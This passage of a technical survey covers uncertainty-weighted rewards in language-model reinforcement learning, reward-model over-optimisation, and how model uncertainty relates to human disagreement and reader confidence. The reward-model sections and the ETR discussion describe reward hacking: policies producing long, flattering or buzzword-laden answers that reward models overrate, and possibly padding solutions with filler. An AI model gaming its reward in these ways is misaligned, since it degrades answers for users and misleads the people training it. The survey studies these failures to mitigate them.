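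## Weighting an external reward by uncertainty

An answer check or a reward model provides the evidence about quality that intrinsic rewards lack. Uncertainty can determine how strongly this external reward changes the policy. Some methods give more weight to tokens where the policy's next-token uncertainty is high, while others give less weight to reward-model scores that are uncertain.

### High-entropy tokens

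GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a correct solution reinforces its punctuation as well as its choice of method. In 2025, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* argued that a minority of tokens, those with high entropy, drives the benefit of RLVR. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) describes the 2025 paper's method as updating the model using only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

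The arithmetic of the update makes this plausible. The model computes each token's probability from a raw score called a logit. When a token with probability p appears in a correct solution, the update raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.7 at p = 0.3, so near-certain tokens contribute little even when they are included.

Yu and colleagues tested how much uncertain tokens matter, using 50 problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had solved. They replaced one token of a solution with a random one and let the model continue. Accuracy fell further when the original token was in the top 5 percent by entropy than when it was in the bottom 5 percent. However, high entropy can also reflect a choice of wording, as in the Edinburgh example. In one of the paper's solutions, "solve" in "we will solve the given equations" has an entropy of 1.73, while most symbols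 in the equations have an entropy close to zero.

### ERPO's gate

ERPO keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a small correction for each token:

1. Measure how much the token's log-probability differs from that of a frozen reference model.
2. Standardise this difference against tokens at a similar relative position in the solutions to the same problem.
3. Reverse its sign if the solution has a negative advantage.
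4. Multiply the result by the gate W, which is close to 1 for uncertain tokens and close to 0 for certain ones.
5. Rescale the corrections, add them to the advantages, and standardise the totals for each problem.

The gate is a sigmoid function of the token's entropy H:

W = 0.01 + 0.99 / (1 + exp(−5(H − m)/s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of entropy over all tokens in the solutions to that problem. If m is 0.3 nats and s is 0.5 nats, a token with an entropy of 0.8 nats gets a weight of 0.99, and one with an entropy of 0.05 nats gets 0.09. The gate therefore multiplies the first token's correction by a factor almost 12 times as large as the second's.

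The corrections are small. With the paper's settings, their standard deviation over a batch is 0.03, compared with about 1 for the advantages on a problem with both right and wrong solutions.

On four mathematics benchmarks, ERPO raised average accuracy from 8.2 to 9.7 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 13.0 to 13.7 percent for a 3B model, and 20.5 to 22.2 percent for a 7B model. Only the 3B comparison used three training runs per method. In a single 3B run, accuracy was 13.7 percent with the gate and 12.6 percent without it, but plain GRPO also scored below its three-run average in that run. The 7B model also lost some variety, solving 25.6 percent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 30.4 percent for GRPO.

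### TIDE and confident deviations

A token that departs from the reference model may be a useful discovery or a confident mistake. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use entropy to tell these apart. Among tokens with large deviations, they found errors in 67 percent of the low-entropy ones and 23 percent of the high-entropy ones. TIDE measures deviation as

d = 1 − Σ_j √(P(j) · P_ref(j))

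where P and P_ref are the next-token probabilities of the policy and the reference model. The value is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For a correct solution, each token gets the score d·h^κ, where h is its entropy divided by the largest possible entropy and κ sets the strength of the gate. Its weight is proportional to exp(score/0.5), with the weights scaled to average 1, and this weight multiplies the advantage.

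With κ = 1, the gate has a mild effect. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has a maximum entropy of 11.9 nats, so a token with an entropy of 1.73 has an h of only 0.15. If that token and a near-certain one with an entropy of 0.05 both have a deviation of 0.6, the uncertain token gets 18 percent more weight.

In wrong solutions, TIDE replaces d with 1 − d so that training does not penalize exploration. This also reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. A near-certain token with a large deviation gets less credit when the answer is right, but also less blame when the answer is wrong.

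Zhang and colleagues compared several sources of token weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Token weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 18% |
| Random, with the same variance | 36% | 18% |
| Entropy only | 39% | 20% |
| Deviation only | 40% | 21% |
| High-entropy tokens, as in the 80/20 method | 41% | 22% |
| TIDE | 43% | 24% |

The random weights are a useful control, showing that uneven weighting alone does not help. TIDE's lead over the 80/20 method is less certain. A separate test in the same paper removes the gate, which should leave only deviation, but lists 38 and 20 percent instead of 40 and 21. The two settings are apparently identical, yet their results differ by up to two points, as much as TIDE's lead, and the difference is unexplained.

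With a 32-billion-parameter model, TIDE reached 60 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 percent for GRPO and 56 percent for FIPO, the strongest competing method. On six other benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, TIDE beat FIPO by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

### Rewarding uncertainty that falls along a trace

The Entropy Trend Reward, from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, adds a bonus to correct solutions instead of changing the weights of individual tokens. The method splits a trace into steps at blank lines and measures the next-token entropy H_t after each step. It then computes a running trend:

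S_t = 0.9 · S_(t−1) + (H_(t−1) − H_t), starting from S_1 = 0

The bonus is proportional to the sum of the S values. Wrong answers get a reward of −1 whatever their entropy, so the model gets no bonus for being confident in them.

Suppose one trace's entropy goes 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and another's goes 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.2. Both fall by 0.8 in total, but the sums are 1.92 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The first trace receives a larger reward because its entropy fell earlier.

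| Model | Accuracy before | Tokens | Accuracy after | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1% | 8,500 | 68.0% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 8,700 | 77.1% | 4,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 8,900 | 79.1% | 5,100 |

These figures are averages over four benchmarks, with one greedy answer per question. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from finishing within the limit of 16,384 tokens, since the original models averaged about 12,000 on AIME problems. Without the check on correctness, the DeepSeek model's traces shrank to about 700 tokens, and its accuracy on one competition set was 65.0 percent instead of 87.5. Rewarding low entropy in addition to correctness also shortened the traces but improved accuracy less.

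Xiong and colleagues argue that extra steps are rewarded only if they keep reducing uncertainty, but their formula does not guarantee this. If the first trace had a fifth step with no change in entropy, its sum would rise from 1.92 to 2.52, because most of the earlier trend carries over. Their models did not exploit this, but longer training might teach a model to pad its solutions with low-entropy filler.

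### Entropy collapse under an answer check

Token entropy usually falls during RLVR even when lower entropy isn't rewarded. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trace this collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different subsets of its tokens, and also tried adjusting the weight of positive advantages to hold entropy near 0.2.

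| Tokens used for training | Entropy | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 0.02 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Advantage zero or positive | 0.01 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Advantage zero or negative | 0.88 | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| All, with adjusted weight on positive advantages | 0.19 | 45.7% | 19.4% |

They attribute the collapse to likely tokens appearing more often, so that positive advantages reinforce them more often. Likely tokens must also earn higher advantages than unlikely ones, a condition identified in earlier theoretical work that the paper cites. Frequency alone is not enough because, if every sampled token has an advantage of 1, a token with probability 0.9 gains 0.1 on its logit each time the model samples it and loses 0.9 each time the model samples something else, and these changes average out to zero.

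Collapse coincided with worse confidence scores. After GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong solutions, and the gap between them narrowed. Adding a training term that lowered entropy worsened this, while one that raised entropy reduced it. Jin and colleagues call the problem miscalibration, although a narrower gap between right and wrong answers is closer to a loss of discrimination.

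Preventing entropy collapse did little to improve accuracy. The adjusted weights raised it by 0.7 points on mathematics but lowered it by 1.7 points on the other tasks. Entropy is still worth monitoring, but higher entropy does not necessarily mean a better model.

### When the reward model is wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy using a reward model, which is itself trained on a limited set of human comparisons. As the policy changes during training, it produces outputs unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. The policy then learns to produce more of these overrated outputs, which is called over-optimisation.

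*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao and colleagues (2023) with establishing that, as training went on, the reward model's scores diverged from those of a stronger model that stood in for human judgment. Common symptoms of this divergence are longer answers and flattery.

Randomness in training can add to the problem. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. They also simulated a choice among three options in which the worst had the least reliable score. A policy that ignored reliability did worse than choosing at random in 39 percent of cases, while one that accounted for reliability did so in 0.15 percent.

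### Ensembles and lower bounds

The early remedy was to score each output with an ensemble of reward models and use the disagreement among their scores as the uncertainty estimate. Suppose four reward models give output A the scores 8, 9, 8 and 3, and output B the scores 6, 7, 6 and 5. A has the higher mean, 7 against 6. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviation is 2.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so subtracting it once gives A a reward of 4.3 and B a higher reward of 5.2.

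In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on similar data can share a weakness. If they all overrate long answers, they agree on a high score and even the cautious rules give a high reward, just as semantic entropy stays low when a model repeats the same mistake.

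Reward models can also give different scores without disagreeing about which output is better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. One reward model may give two outputs 8 and 7 while another gives them 3 and 2, yet both score the first one point higher. Some of the spread in the Superman scores may be of this kind, so it is safer to compare differences. In the example above, A minus B is 2, 2, 2 and −2, so one reward model does rank B above A.

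Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the output's score, so the policy changes least where scores are unreliable. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this rule and 80 without it, using an ensemble of ten reward models. With the rule, 5 percent of policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29 percent without it. The average reward was statistically the same. The test treated a larger reward model's scores as the true rewards, so that model's errors affect these results.

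### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules approximate one formula for K scores r_i:

cautious reward = −β · ln[ (1/K) · Σ_i exp(−r_i/β) ]

The derivation assumes an adversary who can shift belief towards the low scores but incurs a penalty, set by β, for departing from the ensemble's distribution. The result approaches the mean score when β is very large, because the penalty prevents almost any shift, and the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The paper suggests using the value of β that already sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which removes one setting to tune.

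| Rule | Output A: 8, 9, 8, 3 | Output B: 6, 7, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean minus variance/2β, β = 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Full formula, β = 10 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

The choice of β can determine which output gets the highest reward. The normal approximation can be too cautious. At β = 0.5 it gives A a reward of −0.3, below every score in the ensemble, while the full formula gives 3.7. The paper still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because one low score can dominate the full formula. With five reward models, though, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent. The paper's analysis is theoretical and includes no training runs.

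### UARM: one reward model with an interval

Running several large reward models is expensive. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a single model to predict a range of possible rewards, and use conformal prediction to set the width of the interval. Their method, UARM, converts that width into a noise variance n_i for each output. It then subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate v of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

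A_i = [v / (v + n_i)] · (r_i − mean) / √v

The paper's example has four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean score is 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others. The variance of the group's scores is about 44, so v is about 18, and the advantages become −0.22 and +0.40.

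UARM cuts the reward for the long response by three quarters, but it penalizes the good response slightly more than before. The unreliable score of 20 still raises the mean that UARM subtracts from every reward. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would address this. The printed formula for converting interval width to noise also makes the noise variance four times too large, because it divides the full width by a normal quantile when the correct calculation for a normal distribution uses half the width.

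Pan and colleagues tested the reward model but did not report training a policy with it. On the half of the outputs with the lowest uncertainty, its predictions explained 54.3 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7 percent for the best alternatives. They state in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but in the limitations section they leave testing it in policy training to future work. Conformal intervals are also harder to rely on during over-optimisation, because the policy moves away from the data used to set their width.

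### Asking a stronger judge

A system can replace an uncertain score with a better one instead of discounting it. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two responses and to estimate its uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. When that distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before naming the better response or a tie. A response's advantage is its average margin over the other responses to the same prompt.

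The threshold counts only epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge, because a stronger judge may not help where people themselves would disagree.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the small model alone ranked 68.0 percent of pairs correctly, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, alone ranked 88.1 percent correctly. Sending the most uncertain 26.7 percent of pairs to the judge raised the small model's accuracy to 76.6 percent, compared with 73.5 percent when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so a comparison at equal running time is fairer. On another benchmark, at about 540 seconds, accuracy was 90.6 percent with uncertain pairs and 89.1 percent with random ones, even though the judge received more pairs under random selection.

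The benefit shrank when Xu and colleagues used the comparisons to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy won 28.1 percent of comparisons when trained without the judge, 28.5 percent with the judge called on random pairs and 29.8 percent with it called on uncertain pairs. Both selection methods sent about 18 percent of pairs to the judge. Xu and colleagues trained one policy per setting, so a difference of this size could partly reflect chance.

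### Why the weights point in opposite directions

Training can give more weight to tokens the policy is uncertain about and less weight to scores the reward model is uncertain about. These rules are compatible because they concern different models' uncertainty. If a policy gives two solution methods equal probability and an answer check accepts the solution that uses the first, a strong update is useful because the policy has not yet settled on a method and the reward is reliable. If four reward models disagree about an essay, the update may push the policy in the wrong direction, so a weak one is safer, however certain the policy was about each word.

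A system could therefore multiply the two weights. For example, an uncertain token with a weight of 0.99 would get a combined weight of about 0.15 if its output's score had a reliability of 0.15. It is an open question how well this combination works, because Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their token weights with right-or-wrong rewards.

An answer check can be wrong too. If it rejects a correct answer in an unusual format, a token gate concentrates the mistaken penalty on the model's most open choices. These tests can reveal such problems:

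1. Have people mark a few hundred outputs, including some from late in training, and measure how often the check or reward model is wrong.
2. Compare a token gate with random weights of the same variance, using at least three training runs for each.
3. Track token entropy and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If both fall while average accuracy rises, the model is losing alternatives.
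4. Sort pairs of outputs by the reward model's uncertainty. Its accuracy should be clearly lower on the most uncertain pairs, or the estimate is not worth using.
5. During training, have people or an independent judge rate a sample of outputs at regular intervals. If the reward keeps rising and these ratings do not, go back to the last checkpoint where both were improving.

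## Comparing model uncertainty with human uncertainty

People who judge the same item often disagree. Researchers used to treat this as noise and keep only the majority label. Since 2022, many have called it human label variation, a term from Barbara Plank, and treated it as information, because people also disagree when a text is ambiguous or the question is a matter of taste. If models were unsure about the same items as people, researchers could use an uncertainty score to find the items that need several human judges. Most tests have found only a weak relationship between model uncertainty and human disagreement.

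### Three measures of human uncertainty

Researchers most often measure human uncertainty by disagreement within a group, computing the entropy of people's answers as they do for a model's sampled answers. If five people split three to two, the entropy is 0.67 nats. This value describes the group, and each person may still be certain of their own answer.

Self-reported confidence describes the individual. Each person answers and then rates how sure they are, for example from 1 to 6.

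Response time can also indicate an individual's uncertainty, since people usually take longer over choices they find hard. Raw times need cleaning, however. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used 2,100 decisions, each made by three experts, about whether students had explained their mathematics correctly. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, probably because someone left the page open. Burleigh capped each expert's times at their 95th percentile, converted them to standard deviations from that expert's average, and took the median of the three for each decision. Without the conversion, items given to a slow expert would look harder than they were.

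These measures overlap only partly. In Burleigh's data, the correlation between disagreement and response time was 0.32.

### Correlating the two over the same items

The usual comparison has four steps:

1. Choose items that many people have answered, and give the model the same wording and options.
2. Compute the entropy of people's answers to each item.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for the model, such as the entropy of its probabilities for the option labels.
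4. Correlate the two over all items. Spearman's correlation compares rankings, and Pearson's compares the values themselves.

Here is an invented example with four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | People who say yes | Entropy | Model's probability of yes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.33 |
| B | 80% | 0.50 | 97% | 0.13 |
| C | 60% | 0.67 | 30% | 0.61 |
| D | 50% | 0.69 | 55% | 0.69 |

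The two entropy columns rank the questions in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. On question C, however, most people say yes and the model favours no. A high correlation does not mean that a model and people agree, because entropy does not depend on which answer is more popular. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore also measure the difference between the two sets of percentages. That difference is 30 points for C and 5 points for D.

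An early study, *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024), directly compared language models' next-word probabilities with the distribution of people's suggestions. It used 2,687 passages cut off mid-text, with next-word suggestions from about 40 people for each, and measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This share averaged 0.42 between two halves of the human group, 0.64 between people and GPT-2, 0.61 between people and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and 0.76 between people and ChatGPT. GPT-2 differed most from people where their suggestions varied most.

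Calibration error was misleading in the same test. When only the word in the original text counted as correct, ECE was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for people, although the model's probabilities were far from people's choices.

### Opinion surveys

Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used 38 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. At least 5,079 people had answered each question. None had a right answer, so gaps in a model's knowledge should matter less. In March 2025 they reported results for eight measures on small Llama and Mistral models:

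- the probability of each option
- the entropy over the whole vocabulary, over the option labels, and over the ten likeliest tokens (three measures)
- the number of tokens needed to reach 95 percent of the probability
- the model's judgment of whether its chosen option was the best or worst
- the variation in option probabilities among 30 versions of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off
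- the best-or-worst judgment across those 30 versions

Only three measures had a correlation of at least 0.3 with human uncertainty in most models: the entropy of the ten likeliest tokens, the variation among versions, and the option probabilities. The researchers judged the ten-token entropy closest to human uncertainty overall, but its correlation was lower in larger models. A regression that combined several measures reached about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it. With only 38 questions, an unrelated measure would reach a correlation of 0.3 in either direction about 7 percent of the time, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

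In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (August 2025), Moore, Roberts and Watson repeated the test on 2,998 survey questions from the Roper Center archive, using ten Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nine entropy measures, including entropy over the option labels and over the whole vocabulary, had a correlation of at least 0.5 in every model with the entropy of people's answers.

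The models appeared to be unsure about the same questions as people, but their preferences among the answers were much less like people's. Their top choice matched the most popular human answer on 27 to 43 percent of questions. Full rankings of the options were compared using a distance that is 0 for identical orders, 1 for reversed orders and 0.5 on average for random ones. The average distance between the models' rankings and people's was 0.476, close to what random rankings would give.

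### Could the number of options explain this?

The Roper questions offered varying numbers of options, with an average of 3.77. The maximum entropy is 0.69 nats with two options and 1.61 with five. People's answers will therefore tend to have more entropy on questions with more options, and so will a model's probabilities if it spreads them over the labels. Human and model entropy could then correlate even if the model's probabilities didn't depend on the content of the questions.

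Moore and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. It is an inference from their description of the method, which mentions no correction for the number of options. An invented example shows how strong the effect could be:

| Options | People's entropy | Model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Among questions with the same number of options, this model is less certain when people agree more. Yet over all four questions, the Pearson correlation between model and human uncertainty is 0.80.

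The varying number of options also affects the test of top choices. The paper gives the chance of a random match as 26.5 percent, which is 1 divided by the average number of options, 3.77. It should have averaged 1/n over the questions, where n is the number of options, and this gives a higher figure whenever n varies. For example, if half the questions had two options and half had five, the paper's method would give 29 percent, but random guesses would match 35 percent of the time. Some of the models may therefore have done no better than chance.

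None of this proves that the Roper correlations are spurious. A researcher with the data could check by computing the correlation separately for each number of options. Dividing each entropy by its maximum, ln n for n options, is a simpler correction. Reporting how well ln n alone predicts the entropy of people's answers would also help, since a model's score should predict it better than ln n does.

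### Knowledge questions and free answers

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, divided people's entropy by its maximum. They tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, half base models and half tuned to follow instructions.

| Questions | Options | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
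| 421 general-knowledge questions | 4 | Weak to moderate, and the most consistent |
| 504 reading-comprehension questions | 4 | Present in some models only |
| 8,724 opinion questions in the style of a game show | About 5, varying | Consistent but very weak |
| The general-knowledge questions with free answers | None | Almost none |

The game-show questions are the closest to the Roper surveys, so their very weak correlation fits the option-count explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because a typical game-show question asks for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach rather than for a political opinion.

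The result for free answers is also hard to interpret because the human measure for those questions was response time. The models' scores followed response time only sporadically even on the multiple-choice version, so the choice of measure may explain part of the drop.

The hidden states predicted people's disagreement better than the outputs did. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the entropy of people's answers from the hidden state at the last prompt token, and tested it on held-out questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based score. The regression had an advantage because, unlike the output scores, it was trained on human data. It may also have learned which topics divide people, without measuring the model's own uncertainty. Training the same regression on the question text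 alone would help separate these explanations.

### Judging texts and images

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 vision-language models on entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely true, definitely false or undetermined given some evidence. The evidence for each of the 225 statements was a photograph in one version of the task and a written description of that photograph in the other. The same five people judged both versions, explained each choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

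People often disagreed while feeling sure. With written evidence, their average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. With photographs, the figures were 5.4 and 4.8. In one example, the description and the photograph both showed a dog playing with a football, and people judged the statement that the dog was happy. Three called it undetermined and two called it true, and each person gave the same answer in both versions. They disagreed about how much one can infer from a playing dog, which a clearer picture would not settle. Over the whole set, replacing text with a photograph reduced disagreement on 63 statements and increased it on 85.

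Riedler and colleagues found that the models' entropy correlated only weakly with human uncertainty, measured by people's disagreement and by their low confidence. The median correlation across all models and both measures was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for photographs. Every item had the same three labels, so differences in the number of options could not have inflated these correlations.

With only five judges, however, the correlations are probably too low. If 80 percent of all people would choose a label, a group of five will be unanimous a third of the time, and the item will wrongly appear to have no disagreement. Surveys with thousands of respondents avoid this problem.

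Studies of other tasks with fixed labels found similar or somewhat higher correlations. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose among 28 labels for 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters.

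Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 for image classifiers. They also report that on 50.4 percent of the images in one dataset, all eight classifiers agreed while people were divided. That figure overstates the mismatch, because about 51 people labelled each image and a single dissenter counted as division. If each person clicked the wrong label 1 percent of the time, about 40 percent of unambiguous images would count as divided.

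Stated confidence can also follow human difficulty. Burleigh asked three small commercial models to grade the students' explanations and state the probability that each judgment was correct:

| Model | Confidence when experts agreed | When they split | Correlation with response time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.27 | 0.76 |
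| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.68 |

The models whose confidence fell most on hard decisions were also the best at recognising their own errors. With only three models, this could be a coincidence. Gemini's result is more simply explained by its confidence ratings, which took only three different values across all 2,100 decisions.

### What instruction tuning changes

On the general-knowledge questions, Moore and colleagues found that instruction tuning made almost every uncertainty measure less similar to human uncertainty. It also made many of the measures less well calibrated, although some became better calibrated on free-form answers.

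Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found an effect in the same direction across a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants. They scored each model by the probability it gave to participants' actual responses. Models tuned for instructions or reasoning scored lower than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

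Tuned models usually give less varied answers, but this does not fully explain the gap. Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely response matches people's choices less often after tuning. If tuning only made that response more likely, it would match them as often as before.

The way researchers obtain a model's estimates also matters. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked tuned models to write the percentage of people who would choose each option, but used token probabilities for base models. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option the same percentage, Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 with tuning and 13.3 without. Tuning improved scores on questions where people largely agreed but lowered them where people were divided.

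An instruction-tuned model can describe human disagreement that its own answers do not reproduce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tracked one model, OLMo-2, through training and found that the model's samples moved further from the requested distribution at every stage after pretraining. The base models it tested were not reliable either.

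Ni and colleagues compared written percentages with repeated sampling. The written percentages better indicated which items people disagreed about in 95 percent of comparisons. They also tested reasoning models trained with RLVR, which rewards a single right answer. On items with strong disagreement, these models came closer to people's percentages than ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Prompting the chat models to reason step by step usually helped. Asking a chat model for percentages is therefore a better way to find items that will divide people than sampling a reasoning model.

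Training on human responses can restore the match between model and human uncertainty. In Inoshita and colleagues' test, a small classifier trained on the emotion labels reached an entropy correlation of 0.47, twice that of the general models. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence near 1 when annotators agree and closer to 0.5 when they are divided.

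### Human-like uncertainty and calibration

A model's uncertainty can match people's without indicating whether its answers are right. Suppose people answer two factual questions with two options each. On the first, 95 percent choose the wrong answer because of a shared misconception, and on the second they split evenly. A model that copies these percentages matches human entropy exactly, but it is 95 percent confident in a false answer to the first question. A better-informed model might give the right answer to both questions with 99 percent confidence. It would be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its entropy would be about 0.06 nats on both, so its entropy wouldn't show that people disagree more about the second.

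In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish two readings of a model's probabilities. A probability of 0.6 can mean that the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, or that 60 percent of people would choose it. Only the second reading makes sense for an opinion question, because no answer is correct. They argue that one distribution cannot represent both, because equal probabilities could mean either that all the answers are plausible or that the model does not know. They propose using the model's probabilities to represent human variation and a separate predictor to estimate the model's errors.

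Moore and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better calibrated than people. On the general-knowledge questions, they calculated a human calibration error of 0.226 with confidence based on disagreement and 0.210 with confidence based on response time. For free answers, the error with response time was 0.445. On the multiple-choice version, every model had at least one measure with an error of about 0.1 or less.

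The two calculations are too different to support that conclusion. The human figure is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on each question, while the models' figure is ECE, where errors within a bin can cancel. For example, if two questions both have a confidence of 0.7, and 90 percent of people answer one correctly and 50 percent the other, the human method gives an error of 0.2 and ECE gives zero. Disagreement and response time are also indirect measures of confidence. Asking people how sure they are and computing ECE from their replies would allow a fair comparison.

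### When a match is useful

The main argument for human-like uncertainty is that it makes a model easier to predict. People learn from experience which questions other people find hard. If a model struggled with the same questions, users could use that knowledge to decide when to check its answers. Human-like uncertainty is also useful when the aim is to learn about people, for example to find survey questions that will divide respondents or posts that need more than one moderator.

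Moore and colleagues also give the opposite argument, that differences let people and models compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20 percent of the errors in a set of documents, and a model's uncertainty score also misses 20 percent. If the two miss errors independently, only 4 percent of the errors escape both. If the model is uncertain in exactly the same places as the reviewer, they miss the same errors and 20 percent escape both.

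A developer who wants to use a model as a second check on human work should measure how many errors the model flags that the reviewer missed. A low correlation between the model's uncertainty and human uncertainty is not enough, because random scores would also have a low correlation with human uncertainty.

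## How people read a model's expressed confidence

Each answer involves three kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is what a program can compute from the model's probabilities or hidden states. Expressed confidence is what the answer conveys to a reader through a number, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or an assured tone. Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

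*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a multiple-choice question. The model gives option C an internal probability of 0.46 and then writes an explanation for choosing it. A reader who sees only the question and the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The right answer is A, so the Brier score is 0.90 for the reader and 0.21 for the model. If the loss from a wrong answer is four times the gain from a right one, as in the earlier example, this reader would act on the answer, but someone who knew the model's internal probability would not.

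A model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has, and readers can miss information that it does convey. As an example of the first problem, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence was close to chance.

### The gap between models and readers

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to each estimate the probability that 40 model answers were right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on 350 multiple-choice questions for each model, and from GPT-4o mini, on 336 trivia questions. The study measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter of its chosen option, or as P(True) for the trivia answers.

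In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The "matched" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| Model | ECE, internal | ECE, readers, default | ECE, readers, matched | AUROC, internal | AUROC, readers, default | AUROC, readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
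| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

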